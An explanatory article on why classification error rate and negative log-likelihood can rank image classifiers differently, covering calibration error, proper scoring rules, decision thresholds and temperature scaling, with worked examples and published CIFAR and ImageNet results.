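# Classification error and negative log-likelihood: why they can rank models differently, and what each says about a model's uncertainty

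## What do error rate and negative log-likelihood measure?

An image classifier takes a picture and picks one label for it from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "frog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for every label on the list and use the most probable label as their answer. Researchers can score this output in two ways. The error rate is the share of images on which the answer is wrong. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on how much probability the network gave to the correct label, whether or not that label was its answer. The two metrics usually improve together, but when they don't, which model looks better depends on the metric used.

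### From an image to a guess

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers: the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. It passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, using weights that training has adjusted. The last layer outputs one number per class. These raw class scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class k is

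pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

Suppose a network produces logits of 1.95 for cat, 0.69 for dog and 0 for frog from a blurry photograph. Their exponentials are 7.03, 1.99 and 1.00, which add up to 10.02, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The network predicts "cat".

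The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting classifiers' probabilities, points out. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides every logit by the same number, which changes the differences and so the probabilities.

### Scoring the guess and scoring the probability

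For n test images, write yᵢ for the correct class of image i, ŷᵢ for the class with the highest probability, and pᵢ(yᵢ) for the probability of the correct class. Then

error rate = (number of images with ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ) / n

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(yᵢ)

with ln the natural logarithm. Accuracy is one minus the error rate. Lower is better for both metrics.

If the blurry photograph shows a cat, it adds no error, and its NLL is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. If it shows a dog, it counts as one error and its NLL is 1.61. If it shows a frog, it also counts as one error, but its NLL is 2.30 because the network gave frogs half the probability it gave dogs. The NLL is above zero even when the guess is right. For a correct guess of "cat", it would fall from 0.36 to 0.01 if the probability rose from 0.70 to 0.99, but the error rate would stay the same.

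The lowest possible NLL is zero, which a model reaches only by giving probability 1 to the correct class every time. NLL has no upper limit, because −ln p grows indefinitely as p approaches zero. An average NLL is easier to interpret when converted back to a probability: exp(−NLL) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct classes. For example, an NLL of 0.36 corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.70.

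Papers define NLL in slightly different ways. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses a sum over the test images instead of an average. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) drops the minus sign and reports the average log-likelihood, so higher is better. Neither choice affects how models rank on a given test set.

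Most classifiers also minimise NLL during training, where it is usually called cross-entropy loss. Error rate is hard to minimise directly. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves every top class the same, so the error rate stays flat and gives the training algorithm no direction to move in. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) gives this as the reason for training on a smooth substitute. Researchers usually train a network on NLL and report its error rate as the main result.

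### The test images, and what a blind guess scores

Much of the research on these metrics uses three public image collections. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes two of them, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which he created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. CIFAR-10 has ten classes that do not overlap, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrower classes, so a model has to distinguish maples from oaks and otters from seals. Each collection has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 pixels on a side, with the test images divided equally among the classes.

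ImageNet is much larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the annual competition that produced the version in common use. This version has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, and 1,281,167 training photographs from Flickr and other search engines. The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images hidden, so researchers generally report results on the 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. The photographs vary in size, but networks typically take a 224 by 224 pixel version, the input size that *Exploring the Vision Processing Unit as Co-processor for Inference* (2018) gives for the network GoogLeNet.

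A forecast that ignores the image and gives each of K classes probability 1/K has an NLL of ln K, whatever the correct answers are. This makes ln K a useful baseline, because a model with a higher NLL has done worse, on average, than a forecast that uses no information about the image.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Images for evaluation | NLL of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
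| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 10,000 (test) | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 10,000 (test) | 4.61 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | varies; often 224 × 224 as input | 50,000 (validation) | 6.91 |

NLL values from different datasets can't be compared directly. An NLL of 1.0 means the model gives the correct class a typical probability of 0.37, which is weak when there are ten classes but respectable when there are a thousand.

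### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class, which is 0.70 for the blurry photograph. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In Guo and colleagues' example, if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident model is right more often.

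To check this, researchers sort the test predictions into bins by confidence and compute the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, in which each bin counts in proportion to its size:

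ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, accₘ is the share of them that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. For example, suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are correct, so its accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The second holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.60, and 24 of them are correct, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

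Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins on older and newer networks. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2015, was far more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, because its confidence exceeded LeNet's by more than its accuracy did.

Models shouldn't be ranked by ECE alone, because a worthless model can get a perfect score. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to every class on every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, so its confidence is always 0.1. Each class contains exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 images, so the model's accuracy is also 0.1 whichever class the tie-breaking rule selects, and its ECE is zero. Its error rate is 90%, and its NLL is 2.30, the value for blind guessing. Ashukha and colleagues list this among the faults of ECE, along with the fact that it ignores every probability except the top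 one.

The ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.92 and are right 97% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 93% of the time. With ten equal bins, all the predictions fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With 15, the two groups fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.05. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) warns about this kind of cancellation and reports that the ranking of methods for correcting confidence changed drastically with the choice of calibration measure.

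ECE estimates are also statistically biased. With a limited number of images, the accuracy in each bin fluctuates by chance, and because ECE takes absolute values, the fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidences patterned on those of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the usual 15-bin ECE was still well above zero. Wide bins can also bias the estimate downward by hiding real errors. The overestimate may differ from model to model, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes, so it can change how models rank. Better estimators exist, and Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, propose one that needs no bins. A better estimate of calibration error would still give the constant forecast a perfect score, because that forecast is calibrated.

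### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is any formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Statisticians have a standard test for whether such a rule suits probabilities, which is whether it is proper. Let q be the true class probabilities and p the forecast. The rule is proper if no p scores better than q on average over outcomes drawn from q, and strictly proper if every p other than q scores worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They treat scores as rewards to maximise. This report treats them as losses to minimise, as does most later work according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

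One line for each metric settles where it stands:

expected NLL = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ + Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ)

expected error = 1 − (true probability of the forecast's top class)

In the line for NLL, the term −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ is the entropy of the true probabilities, and no forecast can alter it. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. NLL is therefore strictly proper. The expected error is as low as it can be whenever the forecast puts the truly likeliest class on top, and the true probabilities do that, so error rate is proper. But so does any other forecast with the same class in the lead, however wrong its numbers, and so error rate is not strictly proper. (Usage is looser in some places: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls accuracy "not a proper scoring rule"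 without the qualification. By Gneiting and Raftery's definitions, accuracy fails only the strict version.)

The other widely used strictly proper score is the Brier score. For each image, it sums over all classes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest). Unlike NLL, it has an upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* compares the two on a yes-or-no question, using the one-sided form of the Brier score. If a forecast gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, its Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and its NLL is 4.6. Raising that probability to 0.999 increases the NLL to 6.9.

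Suppose that, among many photographs like the blurry one, 70% show cats, 20% dogs and 10% frogs. The table gives the average score of each of three forecasts for these photographs.

| Forecast (cat, dog, frog) | Expected error | Expected NLL | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Overconfident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.58 |
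| Underconfident (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The three forecasts have the same error rate, since "cat" leads in all of them. NLL and the Brier score both rank the true probabilities first, as strict propriety requires, but they disagree about the other two. The overconfident forecast is clearly the worst by NLL, but it narrowly beats the underconfident one by the Brier score. Strict propriety doesn't determine how forecasts other than the true probabilities rank against each other, and real classifiers almost never output the true probabilities, so the two scores can rank real classifiers differently. The disagreement seems to be mild in practice, at least for image classifiers. Ashukha and colleagues found a high correlation between log-likelihood and Brier score across a wide range of models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

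## How can a model make fewer mistakes and still have the worse log-likelihood?

A model can make fewer mistakes than another and still have the worse NLL if it gives the correct answer almost no probability when it is wrong. This can happen even with only ten images.

### One confident mistake

Suppose two models label the same ten photographs as cat or dog. Model A gives every guess a probability of 0.999 and is wrong once. Model B gives every guess a probability of 0.8 and is wrong twice. When a guess is wrong, the correct class has the remaining probability, which is 0.001 for A and 0.2 for B.

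| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a correct guess | −ln 0.999 = 0.0010 | −ln 0.8 = 0.2231 |
| Loss on a wrong guess | −ln 0.001 = 6.9078 | −ln 0.2 = 1.6094 |
| Total from correct guesses | 9 × 0.0010 = 0.009 | 8 × 0.2231 = 1.785 |
| Total from wrong guesses | 1 × 6.9078 = 6.908 | 2 × 1.6094 = 3.219 |
| NLL | 6.917 / 10 = 0.69 | 5.004 / 10 = 0.50 |
| Error rate | 10% | 20% |

A's single mistake accounts for 99.9% of its loss. Its nine correct guesses can't offset that, because the loss on an image is never negative. B's loss is above zero on every image but never more than 1.61. Although A is right nine times out of ten, its NLL is almost exactly ln 2 = 0.693, the same as if it had given the correct label a probability of 0.5 on every image.

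The result depends on A's exact confidence. If that confidence were 0.99 instead of 0.999, A's NLL would be 0.47 and A would do better than B on both metrics. B is calibrated, since it is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.8, while A is overconfident. Temperature scaling removes this reversal, but the two metrics can also rank calibrated models differently.

Le Roux (2018), in *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers*, deliberately produced a similar trade-off. Le Roux trained linear classifiers on NLL, then repeatedly reweighted each training example by the probability that the current model gave to its correct class, so badly misclassified examples had little influence on training. On Covertype, a two-class dataset with 581,012 examples, the test error fell from 36.3% to 32.9%, while the NLL on validation data rose. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the test error fell from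 7.5% to 7.0%. But on a dataset named Alpha, the NLL rose and the error stayed the same.

Le Roux's explanation is that a simple model can't fit every example, and training on NLL uses much of its limited capacity on examples far on the wrong side of the boundary. A small adjustment could instead correct misclassified examples close to the boundary. The effect should be weaker for a model flexible enough to fit both kinds.

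### Every threshold at once

A more general explanation of why the two metrics differ starts from how people use a probability. It applies exactly when there are two classes, in which case NLL is often called log loss.

Suppose a clinic treats a patient whenever the model's probability of disease, p, is above a threshold c. Let the loss be c for treating a healthy patient and 1 − c for failing to treat a sick one. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so we can scale them to add up to one. If the true probability of disease is η, the expected loss is c(1 − η) with treatment and (1 − c)η without it. Treatment has the lower expected loss exactly when η is above c, so c is also the right threshold.

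Now take a patient who has the disease. A forecast of p leads to a missed case at every threshold from p up to 1. Add up the costs of those misses, giving each threshold a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)):

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) · 1/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ₚ¹ dc/c = −ln p

For a healthy patient, the forecast leads to needless treatment at every threshold below p:

∫₀ᵖ c · 1/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫₀ᵖ dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − p)

These are the patient's NLL in the two cases. NLL is therefore the total penalty for the mistakes a forecast would cause at every possible threshold, with a particular weight on each threshold. Error rate depends only on the mistakes at the threshold c = 1/2, where both kinds are penalized equally.

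Buja, Stuetzle and Shen set out this view in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (2005) and trace it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Savage (1971). They credit the most general version to Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). By this theorem, essentially every proper scoring rule for two classes is a sum of this kind, and the rules differ only in their weights. A rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight. Error rate has all its weight at a single threshold, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

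The weight in NLL is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01, and it rises in the same way towards 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes the weight more simply as uniform in the log-odds of the threshold c, ln(c/(1 − c)). Equal multiplicative steps in the cost ratio therefore have equal total weight. For example, ratios between 1:1 and 10:1 have the same total as ratios between 100:1 and 1,000:1.

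This explains the result for the ten photographs. Suppose a photo library can either accept a model's label or send the photograph to a person. Accepting a wrong label costs c, and sending a correctly labelled photograph to a person costs 1 − c. The library accepts a label when the model's confidence is above c. The total costs over the ten photographs are as follows:

| Threshold c | Cost with model A | Cost with model B | Cheaper model |
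|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | c | 2c | A |
| 0.8 to 0.889 | c | 8(1 − c) | A |
| 0.889 to 0.999 | c | 8(1 − c) | B |
| Above 0.999 | 9(1 − c) | 8(1 − c) | B |

When the threshold c is below 0.8, the library accepts every label from both models, and A costs less because it makes fewer mistakes. From 0.8 up, the library sends all of B's photographs to a person, eight of them needlessly, but it keeps accepting A's labels, including the wrong one, until c reaches 0.999. Between 0.8 and 0.999, the cost of A's wrong label rises with c while the cost of B's needless checks falls. The two costs are equal at c = 8/9, where a wrong label costs eight times as much as a needless check. Above 8/9, B costs less. With the NLL weights, A's advantage below 8/9 adds up to 1.9 and B's advantage above it to 3.8. The difference equals the gap between their total losses, 6.9 for A and 5.0 for B.

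### When the two kinds of mistake cost different amounts

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the weight at a threshold should reflect the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes. Choosing a metric then amounts to describing the decisions the forecasts will be used for.

On this reading, error rate suits someone who always acts on the more likely class and for whom both mistakes are equally bad. Flores and colleagues argue that this is rare in practice. In criminal sentencing, for example, it would mean treating a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. Accuracy is still the usual choice. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML and FAccT, more than half of the papers on two-class classifiers used accuracy.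 Fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule such as NLL or the Brier score.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) measures how much an overconfident model can cost at high thresholds. Brom tested models that read a short request and assign probabilities to a list of possible meanings. The multilingual version of Laya, an open model, was wrong on about 27% of requests in Portuguese. Brom assumed that acting on a wrong answer costs ten times as much as having a person check the request, which puts the threshold for acting at 0.9. With the model's original probabilities, the average cost per request was 0.99 times the cost of a check. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.79 without changing any of the model's guesses, so the error rate stayed the same. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1, the same correction reduced the average from 3.04 to 1.28, so using the model still cost more than having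 a person check every request.

NLL can still be the wrong metric when one kind of error is worse than the other, because it includes thresholds that a particular user will never need. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts of breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, which different guidelines set at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. At these thresholds, a missed case counts as roughly 32 to 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The researchers compared four models, one of which they had adjusted during training for a 2% threshold. That model had the worst NLL, 0.193 against about 0.156 for the others, but it had the best score when they counted only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, 0.0123 against 0.0153.

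Their restricted score raises every forecast below 1.66% to 1.66%, lowers every forecast above 3% to 3%, and then takes the NLL. It subtracts the NLL that a perfect forecaster would get under the same limits and divides the result by the width of the range in log-odds. A user who knows roughly how harmful each kind of mistake is can learn more from this score than from either standard metric. NLL makes more sense when the eventual use is unknown, as it is for most published image classifiers.

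The threshold argument doesn't apply directly to 100 or 1,000 classes, because there are many more kinds of mistake and no single threshold separates the possible decisions. Flores and colleagues leave that case to future work. The log-likelihood penalty for a confident mistake is calculated the same way for any number of classes.

### Is an unlimited penalty a flaw?

The usual complaint about NLL is that it has no upper limit, so a few images with near-zero probabilities for the correct class can dominate the average, and a single zero makes it infinite. The Brier score avoids this because each image can add only a limited amount. In its one-sided form for two classes, an image adds (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class, so it can add at most 1.

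For the ten photographs, model A's Brier score is 0.10 and model B's is 0.16, so A ranks first, as it does by error rate. Under the Brier score, the penalty for A's mistake is about 1.6 times the penalty for one of B's, but under NLL it is 4.3 times. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight of 2, because ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)². (Flores and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which doesn't affect rankings.) NLL's weight grows so fast near 0 and 1 that its total is infinite, which is why its penalty has no upper limit.

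Some infinite scores are only rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax returns exactly zero for a class whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest one. The remedy is to compute the loss from the logits without calculating the probability first. If m is the largest logit and y is the correct class,

−ln p(y) = m − z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − m)

For a logit 110 below the top, this gives a loss of about 110, which is enormous but finite.

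That doesn't help people who only have rounded probabilities. Brom also tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals. On 1,000 requests in English, it gave 780 answers a probability of 1.00, and four of them were wrong. The correct option had a rounded probability of zero in those four cases, so the NLL is infinite if taken literally. Brom reports 0.256, so the calculation must have replaced the zeros with some small positive number. Replacing a zero with 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9, while 10⁻¹² gives 27.6. For four answers in 1,000, that difference changes the average by 0.08, twice Jev's lead over the best Laya model, which had an NLL of 0.298. An NLL computed from rounded probabilities is hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the zeros. The Brier score needs no such choice, and it shows a much clearer gap between the same two models, 0.065 for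 Jev against 0.152 for Laya. Their error rates were 3.8% and 9.9%.

Another workaround is to limit the probabilities before scoring them. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) calls the lack of a limit the main drawback of NLL, and clips all probabilities to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. The loss on any one image is then at most about 6.9. With two classes, this is equivalent to ignoring every threshold outside that range, apart from a constant that is the same for all models. However, the score is no longer strictly proper, because a model that assigns a probability of 0.999 gets the same score as one that assigns 0.999999, even if only one of them is justified.

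Defenders of NLL reply that some mistakes deserve a severe penalty. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives the example of a system that looks for malignant tumours in medical images. If it gives a probability of 0.0 to a tumour that is present, however rarely this happens, it should probably not be in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* also prefers NLL where avoiding catastrophic false confidence matters most.

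The Brier score can also favour a forecast that rules out something that does happen. In an example from *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017), an event has a true probability of 10%. One forecaster always says 0 and another always says 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who calls the event impossible scores better. Their expected NLLs are infinite and 0.40. Similarly, a model that never predicts a rare disease can get a respectable Brier score.

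*The problem with the Brier score*, written for weather forecasters, recommends that they replace the Brier score with likelihood. It appeals to intuition about which of two forecasts is better, and says that its conclusion doesn't depend on a detailed analysis of what users want. Schervish's theorem makes that hard to accept, because both scores are strictly proper and differ only in how much weight they give to different decisions. Someone who will never face a decision with an extreme cost ratio has little reason to prefer NLL.

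More severity is also not always better, even for rare events. In Levinstein's example, a homeowner with a 1% chance of a house fire should pay far more for insurance than one with a 0.01% chance, so that difference matters. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million has almost no practical effect, because both homeowners will act as if there will be no fire. But if the house does burn down, the lower forecast's NLL is 2.3 higher, as it is for any tenfold drop in probability.

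The choice between NLL and the Brier score may matter less when the models are broadly similar. *The Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)* (2018) compared the two scores on classifiers with various systematic faults. Both scores ranked the classifiers in the same order, but NLL responded more strongly to the faults, especially when the classifiers were otherwise close to perfect. NLL may therefore be better at separating very good classifiers whose Brier scores are almost the same. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) includes both scores among its recommended metrics for classifying whole biomedical images.

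## What does temperature scaling change, and what does it leave alone?

Temperature scaling changes how much probability a classifier gives to each class, but not which class gets the most. It can therefore change the NLL a great deal without changing the error rate. If the two metrics rank models differently before scaling but the same way after it, the difference came from the models' general level of confidence.

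### Dividing the logits

For a temperature T above zero, the rescaled probability of class k is

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 gives the original probabilities. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, and lower ones spread them apart. For the blurry photograph, with logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the results are as follows:

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Frog |
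|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

"Cat" leads in every row because dividing two numbers by the same positive number never changes which is larger. As T grows without limit, every probability approaches 1/K. As T approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1, unless two classes tie for first. Between these extremes, the top probability falls steadily as T rises. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the prediction's entropy and most other measures of its uncertainty rise with T.

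Scaling also works without the logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the total gives the same result:

pₖ(T) = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

This is useful for commercial models that return only probabilities. But a probability rounded to zero stays zero at every temperature, so scaling can't remove the infinite losses that rounding caused for Jev.

Scaling preserves the order of the classes within one image, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose there are nine classes. For one image, a model gives 0.55 to one class and 0.45 to another. For a second image, it gives 0.60 to one class and 0.05 to each of the other eight. At T = 2, the confidences become 0.53 and 0.30, so the first image now has the higher confidence. A system that sends its least confident cases to a person would pick different images after scaling, even though the predicted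 labels stay the same. With only two classes this can't happen, because the rescaled confidence depends only on the original confidence and rises with it.

### The ten photographs again

Model A, with a confidence of 0.999 and one mistake, had an NLL of 0.69. Model B, with a confidence of 0.8 and two mistakes, had 0.50.

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. A confidence of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.999/0.001) = 6.91. A is right nine times out of ten, so a calibrated confidence would be 0.9, which needs a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The temperature that turns one into the other is 6.91/2.20 = 3.14, and A's NLL becomes

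(9 × 0.105 + 1 × 2.303) / 10 = 0.33

B is already calibrated, so its best temperature is 1 and its NLL stays at 0.50. A now wins on both metrics.

| Temperature for A | A's confidence | A's NLL | A's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 1.38 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.69 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 3.14 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 10% |

The temperature doesn't need to be exact, because A has a lower NLL than B at any temperature from about 1.4 to 11.7. At T = 5, both models have a confidence of 0.8, and A has the lower NLL only because it makes one fewer mistake.

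### Fitting the temperature

This example used the same ten photographs to choose the temperature and to score the model. In practice, researchers choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled images that the model didn't see in training, then score the model on other images.

The mathematics is simpler with β = 1/T. Write zᵢ(k) for the logit of class k on image i. The NLL on n held-out images is

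L(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ln Σₖ exp(β zᵢ(k)) − β zᵢ(yᵢ)]

and its slope is

dL/dβ = (1/n) Σᵢ [z̄ᵢ − zᵢ(yᵢ)]

where z̄ᵢ is the average logit for image i, weighted by the rescaled probabilities. The second derivative is the average variance of the logits under those same probabilities. A variance is never negative, so L is convex in β: it has no false minimum in which a search could get stuck. (It isn't convex in T, because the curve flattens out towards ln K as T grows.) Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second.

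Mattei and Loureiro rewrite the slope in a form that is easier to interpret:

dL/dβ = (observed NLL − expected NLL) / β

The expected NLL is the score the model would get on average if the correct answers occurred with the probabilities it gives. It equals the average entropy of the rescaled predictions. At the best temperature the slope is zero, so the observed and expected NLL are equal. Model A's original probabilities give an expected NLL of 0.008, but its observed NLL is 0.69. At T = 3.14, both are 0.33.

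Another way to choose T is to match a different pair of averages. Expectation consistency, a method by Clarté and colleagues that Mattei and Loureiro describe, picks the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. The two methods agree for model A because all its guesses have the same confidence, but in general they give different temperatures.

Matching an average doesn't make a model calibrated at every level of confidence. *CalArena* describes a model that is right only half the time when its probability is 0.6, but 99% of the time when its probability is 0.9. Raising the temperature would lower both probabilities and lowering it would raise both, so no temperature can correct both errors. If there are two classes and half the images fall into each group, NLL is lowest at T = 0.67, which moves 0.9 up to 0.96 but also moves 0.6 up to 0.65, further from the true frequency of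 0.5. The NLL falls from 0.420 to 0.404. Replacing each probability with the true frequency would lower it to 0.375.

Brom notes that a single temperature is known to fail more at some confidence levels than at others, and to fail when the data change after fitting. Temperature scaling is still the standard correction for neural classifiers.

The fit can also fail if the held-out set is so small that the model classifies every image in it correctly. Lowering T then always reduces the loss, so the search drives T towards zero and the model gives its top class a probability close to 1 on every image. Its first mistake on new data would have an enormous loss. A single mistake on the held-out set prevents this, because the loss on that image grows without limit as T approaches zero. The loss then has a single lowest point, provided that the correct classes have above-average logits overall, as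 they do in any useful classifier.

A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of classifying all 100 images in a held-out set correctly. With 5,000 images, the chance is negligible. Mattei and Loureiro suggest two remedies for small held-out sets. One is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never make the model more confident. The other is to add a small penalty to the fit, such as a form of Laplace smoothing.

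### Before and after on CIFAR and ImageNet

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling back to Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter, β, to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated. A fitted value below 1 meant the probabilities "vary too much". Guo and colleagues, who made the method popular for neural networks in 2017, knew of no earlier use of it for calibration.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained on 45,000 images, fitted the temperature on 5,000 and tested on 10,000. For ImageNet, they used 25,000 images for fitting and another 25,000 for testing. The table shows their results. The number after each model's name is its number of layers, and "SD" stands for stochastic depth, a training method that skips randomly chosen layers. The error rate has only one column because scaling didn't change it.

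| Dataset | Network | Error rate | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110 (SD) | 5.64% | 4.12% | 0.60% | 0.2959 | 0.1718 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet 40 | 5.91% | 3.28% | 0.33% | 0.2228 | 0.1750 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.3285 | 0.2102 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 32 | 6.96% | 4.52% | 0.54% | 0.3293 | 0.2283 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet 5 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% | 0.4688 | 0.4590 |
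| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110 (SD) | 24.91% | 12.67% | 0.96% | 1.1157 | 0.8613 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet 40 | 26.45% | 10.37% | 1.18% | 1.0134 | 0.9026 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.4978 | 1.0442 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet 32 | 28.00% | 15.00% | 2.32% | 1.3434 | 1.0565 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet 5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.6639 | 1.6560 |
| ImageNet | ResNet 152 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% | 0.8961 | 0.8657 |
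| ImageNet | DenseNet 161 | 22.57% | 6.28% | 1.99% | 0.9338 | 0.8885 |

The largest change was for ResNet 110 on CIFAR-100. Its NLL fell by 0.45, which means the typical probability the model gave to the correct class rose from 0.22 to 0.35. LeNet's NLL hardly changed, because its confidence was already close to its accuracy.

Within each dataset, the rows run from the lowest error rate to the highest. Before scaling, NLL ranks three pairs of networks in the opposite order from error rate. DenseNet 40 has a lower NLL than the more accurate ResNet 110 (SD) on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Wide ResNet 32 has a lower NLL than the slightly more accurate ResNet 110 on CIFAR-100. After scaling, the two metrics give the same ranking on every dataset.

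This is a small sample, with one trained network of each kind, and the last of the three pairs differs by only 17 mistakes in 10,000 images. But the two DenseNet reversals are what one would expect if ResNet 110 (SD) was the better classifier and was simply overconfident.

### Corrections that can change the answer

Guo and colleagues also tested more flexible corrections. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by one number and adds another, with a separate pair of numbers for each class, so K classes require 2K parameters. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K by K matrix and b is a list of K numbers, so each new logit can depend on all the old ones.

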